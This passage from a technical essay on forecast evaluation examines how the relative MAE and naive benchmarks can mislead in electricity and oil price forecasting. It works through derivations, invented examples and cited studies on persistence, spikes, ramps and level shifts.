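The divisor leaves out the first season because those prices have no earlier test price to compare with, but the model's errors in that season still count. In the Nordic data, the missing week runs from 27 December 2016 to 2 January 2017. It is not a typical week, but it is only 7 of 728 days. Even if the naive error in that week had been three times the average of the other days, including it would raise the divisor by only 2%.

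The difference can be large in short test periods. A four-week test period loses a quarter of the divisor's data, and a one-week period leaves nothing to divide by. In the invented week above, yesterday's price has a naive error of 9 euros under the paper's formula. The documentation's formula drops Monday's error of 31 euros, which lowers the naive error to 5.3 euros and raises the rMAE of the model with an MAE of 4 euros from 0.44 to 0.75.

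The library's default setting is a more likely source of confusion. The paper uses "rMAE" for the version with last week's price, but the function uses the mixed forecast unless the user chooses otherwise. Someone who runs it on the Nordic forecasts with the default setting gets 0.527 instead of the paper's 0.403. The documentation also calls the result a MASE and describes the divisor as an in-sample error, although that error comes from the test period.

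The *Accuracy Metrics* overview page of the epftoolbox library gives the formula only for a lag of one step. Taken literally, this formula compares each hour with the hour before, which isn't a possible day-ahead forecast. Europe's switch to quarter-hour prices can cause another mistake. A lag of 168 steps used to equal one week, but with 96 prices a day it equals only 42 hours, and a week takes 672 steps.

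A table that gives both the MAE and the rMAE can be checked by dividing the first by the second, which should give the same naive error in every row. In El Mahtout and Ziel's table, the result is about 36.5 euros for all 18 models in Germany. *Bridging an energy system model with an ensemble deep-learning approach* (Ben Amor, Möbius and Müsgens, 2024) compares four forecasts of German prices in 2019 and 2020. One comes from a simulation of Europe's power plants, one from a neural network ensemble, and two from combining both methods. The same division gives a naive error of about 9.35 euros for the ensemble and the combinations but 10.08 euros for the simulation.

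Rounding is too small to explain the gap. Perhaps the simulation's figures cover slightly different hours, or one of them is a misprint. With the same divisor as the others, the simulation's rMAE would be 0.65 instead of 0.61. The simulation ranks last either way, so the conclusions of Ben Amor and colleagues don't change, but a reader who looked only at the rMAE would think the simulation somewhat more accurate than its MAE implies.

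### Oil prices and the cost of a weak benchmark

A weak naive forecast can make a model look skilful when it isn't. Economists who study the oil market usually forecast the monthly average of the real (inflation-adjusted) oil price. Their naive forecast, called the no-change forecast, traditionally repeated the previous month's average. Baumeister and Kilian, in *Realtime Forecasts of the Real Price of Oil*, found that models using only data available at the time could have a mean squared error up to 25% lower than the no-change forecast's one month ahead, and up to 24% lower three months ahead.

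Ellwanger and Snudden (2023), in *Forecasts of the real price of oil revisited*, used the price at the end of the previous month as the naive forecast instead of that month's average. This equally simple forecast was significantly more accurate up to a year ahead. All the existing forecasts that had beaten the monthly average one month ahead were less accurate than the end-of-month price at that horizon.

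The monthly average is a poor starting point because it is out of date. Suppose oil climbs steadily from 60 to 70 dollars in January and then averages 71 in February. January's average is 65 dollars, so repeating it gives an error of 6, while repeating the last January price gives an error of 1. A model that forecasts 68 dollars is off by 3, which is half the error from repeating the average but three times the error from repeating the last price.

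Benmoussa, Ellwanger and Snudden (2020), in *The New Benchmark for Forecasts of the Real Price of Crude Oil*, show that the last daily price is the best possible forecast if prices are unpredictable, and that it can be up to 45% more accurate than the average. A short calculation gives nearly the same figure. Let the daily price follow a random walk, with n trading days in a month and a variance of σ² for each day's change. The expected squared errors in forecasting next month's average are:

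Last daily price: σ² × (n + 1)(2n + 1) / (6n)

This month's average: σ² × (2n² + 1) / (3n)

With 21 trading days, these come to 7.5σ² and 14.0σ², so the last price has a 46% lower expected squared error. Neither forecast reflects next month's price changes, but the monthly average also leaves out much of this month's, since a change on the last day moves the average by only 1/21 of its size.

The square root of 7.5/14.0 is 0.73. In a market that nobody can predict, someone who just repeats the last daily price would therefore appear to have considerable skill, with a Theil's U of 0.73 against the traditional naive forecast. This is a larger gain than the 25% reduction in squared error that Baumeister and Kilian reported, which corresponds to a U of 0.87. Real oil prices aren't exactly a random walk, but a 25% gain over the monthly average is no evidence that a model forecasts better than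 the latest daily price.

Benmoussa and colleagues found that traditional oil models became considerably more accurate when they were fitted to month-end prices instead of averages. Even so, only forecasts based on oil futures significantly beat the last price, and only at horizons of more than six months. Models that use daily prices have since beaten it at short horizons too.

A forecaster who has only monthly averages can still use a fairer benchmark than repeating the last one. *IMA (1,1) as a New Benchmark for forecast* (Franses, 2020) argues that an IMA(1,1), or integrated moving average, model is often a better benchmark than repeating the last value. The model's forecast is the last value plus a fixed fraction of the previous forecast's error. For monthly averages of a random walk, the best fraction is about 0.27, and the expected squared error is about 7% lower than for repeating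 the last average. That is much less than the 46% reduction from using the last daily price.

Electricity forecasters can avoid the problem by comparing new models with good existing ones as well as with a naive forecast. Lago and colleagues published a library with their models' code and forecasts for this purpose. El Mahtout and Ziel's best model for Germany had an MAE of 11.55 euros. This was 68% below the naive forecast's MAE, but only 17% below the 13.95 euros of the library's neural network.

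## When ratios from periods of different price levels can be compared

In the five-year example, the model's rMAE was 0.60 in both calm and volatile years because the example fixed its error at 60% of the naive error. Anyone who compares the rMAE of real years makes the reverse inference, from equal ratios to equal skill. Harkin and Liu (2024) recommend the metric for this purpose in *Forecasting Day-Ahead Electricity Prices in the Integrated Single Electricity Market*. They studied Irish prices from October 2018 to September 2022 and consider the rMAE useful for "analysing periods with significant price changes".

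*Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) describes relative measures as a way to adjust for how difficult each series is to forecast. Weather forecasters use skill scores for the same reason. According to a guide from CAWCR, an Australian research centre, forecasts may be more accurate only because the weather is easier to forecast.

The argument has three premises:

1. The model's error and the naive error have the same unit.
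2. A change in the price level or in volatility multiplies both errors by the same factor.
3. The naive forecast is equally hard to beat in both periods.

The premise that the two errors share a unit is true, since both are in euros, but it only ensures that their ratio has no unit. The MAPE has no unit either, so the argument depends on the other two premises.

### Scaling and shifting prices

Multiply every price and every forecast by a positive constant c. Each error then grows by the same factor:

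|c × y − c × ŷ| = c × |y − ŷ|

This applies to the model's errors and to the naive forecast's, so c cancels in the ratio. Converting the data from euros to cents, for example, can't change the rMAE. Adding a constant a to every price and forecast leaves the errors themselves unchanged:

|(y + a) − (ŷ + a)| = |y − ŷ|

The table applies both changes to a year with an average price of 40 euros. Each of them raises the average to 200.

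| | Average price | Model's MAE | Naive error | MAE / average price | rMAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original year | 40 | 5 | 10 | 12.5% | 0.50 |
| All prices × 5 | 200 | 25 | 50 | 12.5% | 0.50 |
| All prices + 160 | 200 | 5 | 10 | 2.5% | 0.50 |

The rMAE is the same in all three rows. The error as a share of the price falls to 2.5% in the last row, although the forecasts miss by the same amounts as before. The rMAE therefore depends on price movements, not on the price level itself.

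Real years sometimes resemble one of these two cases. In Harkin and Liu's data, the mean Irish price in the first nine months of 2022 was 4.8 times that of 2019 and the standard deviation was 4.4 times as large, which is close to multiplying every price by a constant. From 2019 to 2020, the mean fell by a quarter but the standard deviation fell by only 3%.

The calculation assumes that the forecasts scale or shift along with the prices. The naive forecast does this once the prices it repeats come from the new level, but a fitted model may not. For example, a regression fitted to the 40-euro year might forecast 8 euros plus 0.8 times the last price. When prices are near 40 euros, it is right on average, because 8 + 32 = 40. When they are near 200, it forecasts about 168, which is 32 euros too low. If the naive error is still 10 euros, the rMAE rises to about 3.2.

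The two errors have changed by different factors here, and the ratio correctly reflects that the model has become worse and needs refitting. The ratio is misleading when it changes even though the model uses its information as well as before, which can happen when volatility changes.

### Foreseeable and unforeseeable movements

A price movement has a part that a forecaster could foresee from the available information and a part that nobody could. The naive forecast misses both parts, while the best possible model misses only the unforeseeable one. If the two parts are uncorrelated, their squares add up:

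Naive RMSE² = foreseeable part² + unforeseeable part²

The table shows four invented years, one calm and three volatile. In one volatile year, most of the extra price movement comes from wind, which weather forecasts capture. In another, it comes from sudden power plant failures.

| Year | Foreseeable part | Unforeseeable part | Naive RMSE | Lowest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0.60 |
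| Volatile, both parts tripled | 12 | 9 | 15 | 0.60 |
| Volatile, mostly wind | 12 | 5 | 13 | 0.38 |
| Volatile, mostly plant failures | 5 | 12 | 13 | 0.92 |

Ratios from the calm year and the year with both parts tripled are comparable. But the windy year and the year of plant failures have the same naive error and very different lowest achievable errors, so their ratios are not comparable. A ratio of 0.60 would be the best possible in the calm year. In the windy year, it would mean an error of 7.8 euros, 56% above the lowest achievable, and in the year of plant failures no model could reach it.

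Pohle, Zahn and Lerch (2026) explain in *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* that the best forecast anyone could make from the available information has the lowest possible ratio. This minimum depends on how predictable the variable is, and forecasters usually don't know it. Catt likewise distinguishes how forecastable a series is from how good a model is, since a small error can come from an easy task as well as from a good model.

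Before fitting any model, Catt used the training data alone to calculate the measure that sorted the M4 series into ten groups. It accounted for only 1 to 2% of the variation in the series' error ranks under exponential smoothing and N-BEATS, partly because each score came from a single noisy forecast. Even so, the measure is too weak to correct the ratio of an individual series.

### The lowest reachable ratio

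With a simple model of prices, it is possible to calculate the limit exactly. In a first-order autoregression, the price has a fixed long-run average μ. Each price keeps a fraction φ of the previous price's distance from that average and adds a random shock ε with variance σ²:

y(t) − μ = φ × (y(t−1) − μ) + ε(t)

If φ is 0.5 and the price is 20 euros above average, the expected next price is 10 euros above average. If φ lies between −1 and 1, the series is stationary once it has settled, meaning its average, variance and persistence stay the same over time. The correlation between neighbouring prices, or autocorrelation, is then φ.

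Write V for the variance of the prices. The shocks are independent of earlier prices, so the variances of the two terms on the right add up:

V = φ²V + σ², and therefore σ² = (1 − φ²)V

The best forecast of the next price is μ + φ × (y(t−1) − μ). Its only error is the shock, so its expected squared error is (1 − φ²)V.

The naive forecast's error is y(t) − y(t−1). The variance of this difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, which is φV:

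Expected squared naive error = V + V − 2φV = 2(1 − φ)V

Since 1 − φ² equals (1 − φ)(1 + φ), dividing the best forecast's squared error by the naive forecast's gives (1 + φ)/2. The ratio of the two RMSEs is the square root of this:

Lowest ratio = square root of [(1 + φ) / 2]

If the shocks follow a normal distribution, so do both forecasts' errors. The mean absolute error is then 0.80 times the RMSE for both forecasts. The 0.80 cancels in the ratio, so the formula also gives the lowest rMAE to expect from a model over a long test period.

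The formula contains neither μ nor σ, so in such a market the price level and the size of the shocks can change tenfold without changing the limit, provided the model knows the new average. The limit depends only on persistence, which can differ between two years with the same average price and the same volatility.

The naive forecast in the formula repeats the last price, but electricity forecasters often repeat the price from a week earlier. In a market with one price a day and no weekly pattern, the expected squared error of that forecast is 2(1 − φ⁷)V, because the autocorrelation between prices seven days apart is φ⁷. The best forecast still uses yesterday's price, so the lowest ratio becomes the square root of (1 − φ²) / [2(1 − φ⁷)].

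| φ | Lowest ratio against yesterday's price | Lowest ratio against last week's price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.43 |

When the benchmark is yesterday's price, a ratio of 0.90 is poor if φ is 0, because the best forecast from past prices would have an error 21% smaller. If φ is 0.5, the ratio is within 4% of the lowest that past prices alone should allow. If φ is 0.9, it is below that limit, so a model could reach it only by luck or by using other information.

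Greater persistence lowers the ratio when the naive forecast repeats last week's price, because yesterday's price then contains much more information than last week's, and any sensible model uses it. If persistence rises, a model that keeps its skill could therefore get a higher ratio from an analyst whose naive forecast repeats yesterday's price and a lower one from an analyst whose naive forecast repeats last week's.

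These limits apply to models that use only past prices. Lago and colleagues gave their models two other variables in each market, which is one reason a ratio such as 0.377 in Germany is possible. Extra information lowers the limit by an amount that can also vary from year to year.

### The last price, the average and a combination of both

Meteorologists have long known that no single naive forecast is the most accurate everywhere. They call the forecast that repeats the last value "persistence" and the one that always gives the long-run average "climatology". *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference* (Murphy, 1992) sets out when each is more accurate and compares them with an optimal combination of the two. The main results were by then over 30 years old, and Murphy was surprised at how little they had affected practice.

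Let r be the autocorrelation between the last known value and the value to be forecast. The combination gives weight r to the last value and 1 − r to the average:

Combined forecast = r × last value + (1 − r) × long-run average

For a stationary series with variance V and autocorrelation r, the expected squared errors are 2(1 − r)V for the last value, V for the average and (1 − r²)V for the combination. The average is more accurate than the last value when r is below 0.5, equally accurate at 0.5 and less accurate above it. The table shows the RMSEs for prices with a standard deviation of 20 euros.

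| Autocorrelation | Last value | Long-run average | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.3 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.5 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 17.3 |
| 0.9 | 8.9 | 20.0 | 8.7 |

Someone who forecasts the average every day would have a ratio of 0.71 against the naive forecast, which repeats the last value, when the autocorrelation is 0, and a ratio of 2.24 when it is 0.9. The forecaster's error is 20 euros in both cases, so the ratio rises only because the naive forecast is more accurate at the higher autocorrelation.

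Using the long-run average as the benchmark doesn't solve the problem, because it becomes easier to beat as a variable becomes more persistent. Its error stays the same while the best forecast's error falls, so the lowest possible ratio drops from 1 at an autocorrelation of 0 to 0.44 at 0.9. *Energy-Aware Earth System Science* (2026), which scores weather models against the long-run average, argues that a more predictable variable has a more skilful naive forecast, which is harder to beat. If "more predictable" means more persistent, this is true of the last value but not of the long-run average.

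Murphy accepted the general view that the most accurate naive method should be the standard. Voyant, Notton and colleagues (2022) agree in *Benchmarks for Solar Radiation Time Series Forecasting* and advise forecasters to test all the available options. However, the best option may be the last price in one year and the average in another, which would make the two years' ratios incomparable. Combining the two avoids this problem because a single rule moves toward the average or the last value as persistence changes.

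The combination also comes closest to making the naive forecast equally hard to beat in different periods. Voyant and colleagues show that it is the same as the forecast from a first-order autoregression. In a market that follows such a process, a model that uses only past prices therefore can't be expected to achieve a ratio below 1, however persistent prices are. Murphy warned that adopting this benchmark would lower the skill scores of many weather forecasts, though the forecasts would be no less accurate.

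*Making reference solar forecasts with climatology, persistence, and their optimal convex combination* identifies autocorrelation as the main guide to choosing a benchmark. *Verification of deterministic solar forecasts* recommends an RMSE skill score measured against the optimal combination of climatology and persistence, and says the score allows comparisons across places and periods, "with appropriate caveats".

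The main caveat for prices is that combining the last value with the average only works well if the average is stable. Solar forecasters get a more stable average by comparing measured sunlight with what a clear sky would provide, but Voyant and colleagues had no equally simple model for temperature or wind. Electricity prices also lack such a fixed reference. Suppose a forecaster calculates an average of 40 euros and an autocorrelation of 0.5 from years of low prices, and prices then settle near 200. The combination forecasts about 120 euros and misses by 80. A model with an MAE of 25 euros would have a ratio of 0.31, even if repeating the last price would have given an error of only 20.

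An average over the past few months would follow the price level more closely, but the forecaster would have to choose the number of months. Calculating the average from the test period would solve the problem, but the benchmark would then use information that nobody had at the time. The combination therefore works best where the price level is fairly steady and persistence changes, and it can fail badly after the price level changes a lot.

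### Splitting a change in the ratio

A ratio can rise because the model's error grew or because the naive error shrank. For small changes, a simple rule separates the two:

Percentage change in ratio ≈ percentage change in model's error − percentage change in naive error

For small changes, the percentage change in the ratio is roughly the percentage change in the model's error minus that in the naive error. If the model's error grows by 10% and the naive error by 6%, subtraction gives a rise of 4%, close to the exact figure of 3.8% (1.10/1.06 ≈ 1.038). Subtraction is useless for large changes. If the model's error grows fivefold and the naive error threefold, it gives 400% − 200% = 200%, but the ratio rises by only 67% (5/3 ≈ 1.67). Dividing the growth factors is therefore better than subtracting percentages in volatile periods.

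The table starts from a ratio of 0.50 and shows four ways in which it could reach 0.60.

| | Model's MAE | Naive error | rMAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 5 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Only the model's error changes | 6 | 10 | 0.60 |
| Only the naive error changes | 5 | 8.3 | 0.60 |
| Both errors shrink | 3 | 5 | 0.60 |
| Both errors grow | 30 | 50 | 0.60 |

An error of 3 euros and an error of 30 euros give the same rMAE if the naive error is also ten times larger, although the difference matters to a trader. Anyone who compares ratios from different years should therefore report the model's MAE and the naive error for each year. The rMAE can worsen by 20% even when the forecasts become more accurate in euros, because the naive error may fall by a larger percentage than the model's.

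This happened with US inflation, which the economists Stock and Watson described as having become "both harder and easier to forecast". Inflation was much less volatile than in the 1970s and early 1980s, and the RMSE of naive forecasts had fallen sharply since the mid-1980s. But standard models had lost much of their advantage over simple ones. These included Phillips curve models, which forecast inflation from unemployment or other signs of economic activity. The errors had become smaller and the ratios higher, as in the row where both errors shrink.

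The ratio could have risen even if the models had not become worse. If the foreseeable swings in inflation shrank more than the surprises did, even the best possible model would have had a higher ratio.

The choice of benchmark also matters here. In *Has U.S. Inflation Really Become Harder to Forecast?*, Lanne and Luoto confirmed the result with an ordinary autoregression as the benchmark. When they instead used a noncausal autoregression, in which inflation depends on its future as well as its past values, they found little change in forecast accuracy. They argue that this model describes US inflation better and is therefore the right benchmark.

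Lago and colleagues say that the choice of naive forecast doesn't affect the ranking of models, but this is true only within one test period. When two periods are compared, the choice can change which one the model appears to do better in. Suppose a model's MAE rises from 5 euros in one year to 20 in another, while the MAE of using last week's price rises from 10 to 50 and that of the mixed forecast rises from 8 to 25. The model's ratio then improves from 0.50 to 0.40 against last week's price but worsens from 0.63 to 0.80 against the mixed forecast.

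Comparing with a good second model can help, because that model partly stands in for the unknown best forecast. Suppose a new model's rMAE rises from 0.50 to 0.60 between two years, while the rMAE of the regression model LEAR rises from 0.55 to 0.66. Both ratios grew by 20%, so the new model's error is still 9% smaller than LEAR's, whichever naive forecast is the divisor. This comparison can't reveal a loss of skill that both models share, for example if neither adapts to a new price level.

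### How rough a guide is good enough?

Defenders of the rMAE can reply that it doesn't need to be exact. Lago and colleagues wrote only that it mitigates the problem, and it does so considerably. If both errors grow fivefold with the price level, the ratio removes the entire increase. The distortion from persistence is much smaller. In the first-order autoregression, as φ rises from 0 toward 1, the lowest possible ratio increases by a factor of at most 1.41 against yesterday's price and decreases by a factor of at most 1.87 against last week's.

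This reply is convincing for large differences. If a model's ratio against yesterday's price doubles from 0.5 to 1.0, persistence of this simple kind can't be the whole explanation. The reply does not justify reading much into small differences, such as 0.50 in one year and 0.55 in the next. Changes in the available information can also have a larger effect than persistence. In the invented years above, the limit was 0.38 when wind caused most of the volatility and 0.92 when plant failures did, a factor of 2.4.

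These distortions also don't necessarily average out over many comparisons. If high prices tend to be more persistent, or to come with more surprises, the ratio will be off in the same direction every time. Spikes and steep climbs are likely causes, since they affect the two forecasts differently.

Chance also makes the ratios uncertain, and Pohle and colleagues complain that researchers rarely report how precise their skill scores are. They estimate that precision by repeatedly drawing blocks of consecutive observations from the test period and recalculating the score. They use blocks because forecast errors close together in time tend to be similar, so 100 neighbouring days contain less information than 100 unrelated ones. In a comparison of two models of the US economy, allowing for this similarity roughly doubled the width of the uncertainty range. Applying the procedure to each of two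 years would show whether the difference between their ratios is larger than chance would produce.

Whether a ratio is above or below 1 shows if the model was less or more accurate than the naive forecast, with no allowance needed for how hard prices were to predict. A model whose ratio rises from 0.8 in a calm year to 1.1 in a volatile one was more accurate than a forecast repeating last week's price in the first year and less accurate in the second, even if no model could have done better.

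## How a spike, a ramp or a jump in price changes the ratio

A single extreme price can change the ratio sharply even if the model is as good as before. Like most models, the naive forecast misses a sudden spike. It then repeats the spike one lag later, when the price is back to normal, so it is wrong twice, while a model that misses the spike but doesn't repeat it is wrong only once.

### One isolated spike

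Take 100 hours in which a model is off by 8 euros every hour and the naive forecast by 10, so the rMAE is 0.80. Now suppose that the price shoots up in one hour and both forecasts miss it by 1,000 euros. The errors add up as follows:

Model: 99 × 8 + 1,000 = 1,792

Naive forecast: 98 × 10 + 2 × 1,000 = 2,980

The model's MAE rises from 8 to 17.9 euros, but the naive error rises proportionally more, from 10 to 29.8 euros. The rMAE therefore improves by a quarter, from 0.80 to 0.60 (1,792/2,980). If the training period was calm, with a naive error of 10 euros, the MASE for the same forecasts more than doubles, from 0.80 to 1.79, because it still divides the model's MAE by those 10 euros.

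The lower ratio is correct in the sense that anyone who used the naive forecast would have been badly wrong twice, but the model scores better only because it did not forecast a second spike. A model that is off by 12 euros in every ordinary hour, and so is less accurate than the naive forecast in all of them, would still have an rMAE of 0.73.

As the spike gets larger, the ratio approaches 0.5, regardless of the model's errors in the other hours. The table shows this for three models.

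| Model's ordinary error | No spike | Spike of 100 | Spike of 1,000 | Spike of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 12 | 1.20 | 1.09 | 0.73 | 0.53 |

The spike raises the best model's ratio and lowers the other two. The ranking stays the same, but the differences shrink until the models look almost equally good. With squared errors, a smaller spike is enough to cause this. The ratio of the two RMSEs approaches the square root of 0.5, about 0.707, as the spike grows. A spike of 1,000 euros brings the models with ordinary errors of 4 and 8 euros to 0.706 and 0.708.

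The ratio falls less if the model also partly repeats the spike, as it may if yesterday's price is one of its inputs. If half of the spike carries over into the forecast one lag later, the model is off by 1,000 euros and then by 500, and the rMAE is 0.77. Many electricity models limit this effect by shrinking extreme prices before fitting. Lago and colleagues report that such transformations have become standard because spikes are so common, and that they have replaced logarithms, which are undefined for zero or negative prices.

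One spike in 100 hours is a high rate. In a test year of 8,760 hours, a single spike of 1,000 euros would lower the rMAE only from 0.80 to 0.79, and lowering it to 0.60 would take about 88 isolated spikes.

With the mixed naive forecast, the effect also depends on the day of the week, because the forecast uses yesterday's price on some days and the price from the same day last week on others. It never uses a Friday price, because it forecasts Saturday from the previous Saturday and the next Friday from Thursday. It uses a Monday price twice, on Tuesday and again on the following Monday.

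| Day of the spike | Large errors of the mixed forecast | Ratio from the spike alone |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 3 | 0.33 |
| Friday | 1 | 1.00 |
| Any other day | 2 | 0.50 |

The same missed spike therefore counts three times as heavily against a model on a Friday as on a Monday. If spikes are equally likely on every day, each causes two large errors on average, so this difference may average out over a long test period, but it won't do so reliably over a handful of spikes.

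### Spikes near the edge of the test period

A spike causes two large naive errors, but both count only if they fall inside the test period. If the spike comes at the very end, the naive forecast repeats it after the test period is over. The naive errors then add up to 99 × 10 + 1,000 = 1,990, and the rMAE is 0.90 instead of 0.60. If the spike comes just before the test period, the model's errors are all 8 euros, but the naive forecast repeats the spike at the start of the period, and the rMAE is 800/1,990, or 0.40.

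The formula in the epftoolbox documentation gives yet another set of results, because it builds the naive forecast from test prices only. With a lag of 24 hours, it averages the naive error over the last 76 of the 100 hours.

| Position of the spike | rMAE with a naive forecast for every hour | rMAE with the documentation's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Last 24 hours before the test period | 0.40 | 0.80 |
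| First 24 hours of the test period | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Middle of the test period | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Last 24 hours of the test period | 0.90 | 0.78 |

The documentation's formula ignores spikes from before the test period, which is an advantage here. But it gives more weight to a spike in the middle of that period, because it averages the same two large naive errors over 76 hours instead of 100.

These edges have little effect on the rMAE over a test period of a year or two, but they can distort monthly values. Suppose a spike of 1,000 euros occurs in the last week of a 30-day month and the naive forecast uses the price from a week earlier. With ordinary errors of 8 and 10 euros as before, the rMAE is 0.82 in that month and 0.70 in the next. The model would appear to improve on a monthly chart, although its ordinary errors stayed the same.

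The problem is worse if the forecaster makes the naive forecast only once, before the test period. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* illustrates this with two series that are identical except for an outlier just before the forecasts start. The model makes the same forecasts for both, but its relative error is much lower on the series with the outlier, because the naive forecast uses the extreme value. If a naive forecast repeats the last known day for the next four days, it repeats that day's spike four times. With a spike of 1,000 euros and the same ordinary errors, the rMAE over those 96 hours would be 0.16.

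### Episodes that last for days

Extreme prices often last longer than an hour. Suppose the price rises by a fixed amount, stays there for D time steps and then returns to normal. The naive forecast has a lag of L steps.

If the episode is no longer than the lag, the naive forecast is wrong for all D steps and wrong again for D steps when it repeats them. If the episode is longer, the naive forecast is wrong only for the first L steps, after which it repeats prices that are already high. When the episode ends, it is too high for another L steps. In both cases, the number of wrong steps is twice the smaller of D and L. A model that misses the whole episode, but is right again as soon as it ends, is wrong for D steps. Ignoring ordinary errors, the ratio is:

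Ratio from the episode = D / (2 × min(D, L))

The ratio is 0.5 for any episode no longer than the lag. For longer episodes it is D/(2L), where D is the length of the episode and L is the lag, so it exceeds 1 once the episode lasts more than twice the lag.

| Length of episode | Ratio against yesterday's price | Ratio against last week's price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 day | 0.5 | 0.5 |
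| 2 days | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 days | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 week | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 weeks | 7 | 1 |
| 4 weeks | 14 | 2 |

The effect of a price jump on the ratio depends on the naive forecast's lag. If a daily price rises from 50 to 250 euros for four days and then falls back, a model that always forecasts 50 euros is off by 200 on each of the four days, or 800 in total. Repeating yesterday's price gives an error of 200 on the first day and another on the day after the jump ends, or 400 in total. Repeating last week's price gives an error of 200 on all four days and again on the same days a week later, or 1,600 in total. The model's error is therefore twice that of the daily naive forecast and half that of the weekly one.

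The model missed all four expensive days, yet its error was half that of the naive forecast. Repeating yesterday's price would have scored 400/1,600, or 0.25. A low ratio against last week's price after such an episode may therefore show only that the model had access to more recent prices.

The formula assumes the price is equally high throughout the episode. In hourly power prices, a tense week may instead bring a spike every evening and normal prices at night. The same count then applies to each hour of the day separately. If the 6 p.m. price spikes on four evenings in a row, yesterday's price is wrong on the first evening and on the evening after the last, which again gives a ratio of 2. If the spikes come every other evening, yesterday's price is wrong every evening, and the ratio is back to 0.5.

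### Steady ramps

In a ramp, the price climbs or falls steadily for weeks. If it rises by 3 euros a day and nothing else changes, a benchmark that uses yesterday's price is always 3 euros too low, and one that uses the price from a week earlier is 21 euros too low. A model that is off by 6 euros has a ratio of 2 against the daily benchmark and 0.29 against the weekly one.

Real prices also fluctuate around the ramp, which makes the difference smaller. Suppose that both naive forecasts have normally distributed errors and an MAE of 10 euros when there is no ramp, and that a model's MAE is 8 euros with or without the ramp. The table shows the effect of adding a ramp.

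| Rise per day | Error of yesterday's price | Error of last week's price | rMAE against yesterday's price | rMAE against last week's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 11.5 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 10.3 | 21.5 | 0.78 | 0.37 |

A ramp of 3 euros a day barely affects the daily benchmark's error, because ordinary fluctuations are much larger than one day's rise. But it more than doubles the weekly benchmark's error and so cuts the rMAE by more than half, although the model is no more accurate. A falling ramp has the same effect, so the end of an expensive period can lower the rMAE as much as the beginning.

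*Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* warns that relative measures give misleadingly low values on strongly trending series. It says MASE avoids this problem because the naive forecast's training error also reflects the trend. This is true only if the trend is equally steep in the training and test periods. If the 3-euro ramp starts when the test period begins, the model's MASE with a weekly lag stays at 0.80 while its rMAE drops to 0.37. If the ramp fills the training period and ends when the test period begins, the MASE drops to 0.37 and the rMAE is 0.80.

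### Permanent jumps

When the price jumps to a new level and stays there, a naive forecast with a lag of L days is wrong for L days and then recovers completely. If a model takes A days to adapt, its ratio is A/L, ignoring ordinary errors. A model that adapts in two days therefore scores 0.29 against last week's price (L = 7) and 2 against yesterday's (L = 1). Against last week's price, any model that adapts in less than a week benefits from the jump.

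A model that never adapts is wrong every day, so its ratio grows as the test period gets longer. Models that forecast a return to a long-run average risk this. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, says that this widely used class of economic models makes large, systematic errors after abrupt shifts. Some versions that cope better with shifts turn into naive forecasts, which are often hard to beat.

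*Prediction in Projection* (2018) describes the same weakness in a forecast that averages all past values. If the price is 40 euros for 100 days, then jumps to 200 and stays there, this average is still 80 euros too low after another 100 days, while a forecast that repeats the price from a week earlier is right again after seven days.

After a jump of size S, an exponential smoothing model that corrects a share g of its latest error each day has errors of S, (1 − g)S, (1 − g)²S and so on, which add up to S/g. The weekly benchmark's errors add up to 7S, so the ratio is 1/(7g), which falls as g rises.

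On the day of a one-day spike of size S, the same model's forecast is too low by S. It is then too high by gS the next day, by g(1 − g)S the day after, and so on. These later errors add up to S, whatever the value of g, so the total error is 2S. The naive forecast has the same total error, so the ratio is 1.

| Share of the error corrected each day | Ratio after a jump, against last week's price | Ratio after a one-day spike |
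|---|---|---|
| 100% (yesterday's price) | 0.14 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.29 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.71 | 1 |
| 10% | 1.43 | 1 |
| 0% (never adapts) | grows without limit | 0.5 |

A small correction after a spike adds less error than the table suggests, because ordinary errors partly cancel small ones. Still, isolated spikes favour a model that ignores them, and a model that reacts to new prices loses some or all of that advantage. *postshock* (2026), a paper on software for forecasting after shocks, describes a similar trade-off, citing work by economists Michael Clements and David Hendry. Adding a recent error back into the forecast after a structural change can reduce the bias, but it may make the errors more variable.

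The forecaster has to make this choice before knowing whether the price will fall back, and anyone who calculates the ratio too soon has to interpret it without knowing that either. If the test period ends three days after a price increase that the model missed entirely, the ratio for those days is 1 when the benchmark is last week's price. If the price then falls back, the ratio drops to 0.5 over the following week because the benchmark repeats the three days of high prices. If the price stays high and the model still doesn't adapt, the ratio rises to 2 within two weeks of the increase.

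In hindsight, a fixed rule can tell these cases apart. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* counts a change as a switch between two levels only if it is at least four times the local noise and both levels last. Two constant levels must also fit the data at least 20% better than a straight line. These conditions are meant to exclude isolated spikes and smooth trends.

### An experiment with artificial jumps

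Sprangers, Challu and colleagues (2026), in *SynForecast*, tested how three forecasting methods respond to a jump. They used their own software library to generate panels of 300 artificial monthly series with 144 observations each. They generated the same series again with one permanent level shift, three times as large as the series' median standard deviation. The two versions were identical before the shift, so any difference in forecast accuracy came from the shift.

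Each method forecast the final 18 months in one go. Seasonal Naive repeated the last 12 months of the preceding history. AutoETS, an automatic version of exponential smoothing, used all of that history, while NHITS, a neural network, received only its last 18 months as input. Without a shift, their average MASE values were 1.01, 0.81 and 0.72, respectively. The table shows how much a shift added, averaged over five repetitions of the experiment. The last two columns divide each method's average MASE after the shift by that of Seasonal Naive, which is roughly equivalent to the rMAE.

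| Position of the shift | Seasonal Naive | AutoETS | NHITS | AutoETS / Seasonal Naive | NHITS / Seasonal Naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | – | – | – | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| 72 months before the forecasts | 0.00 | +0.07 | +0.01 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
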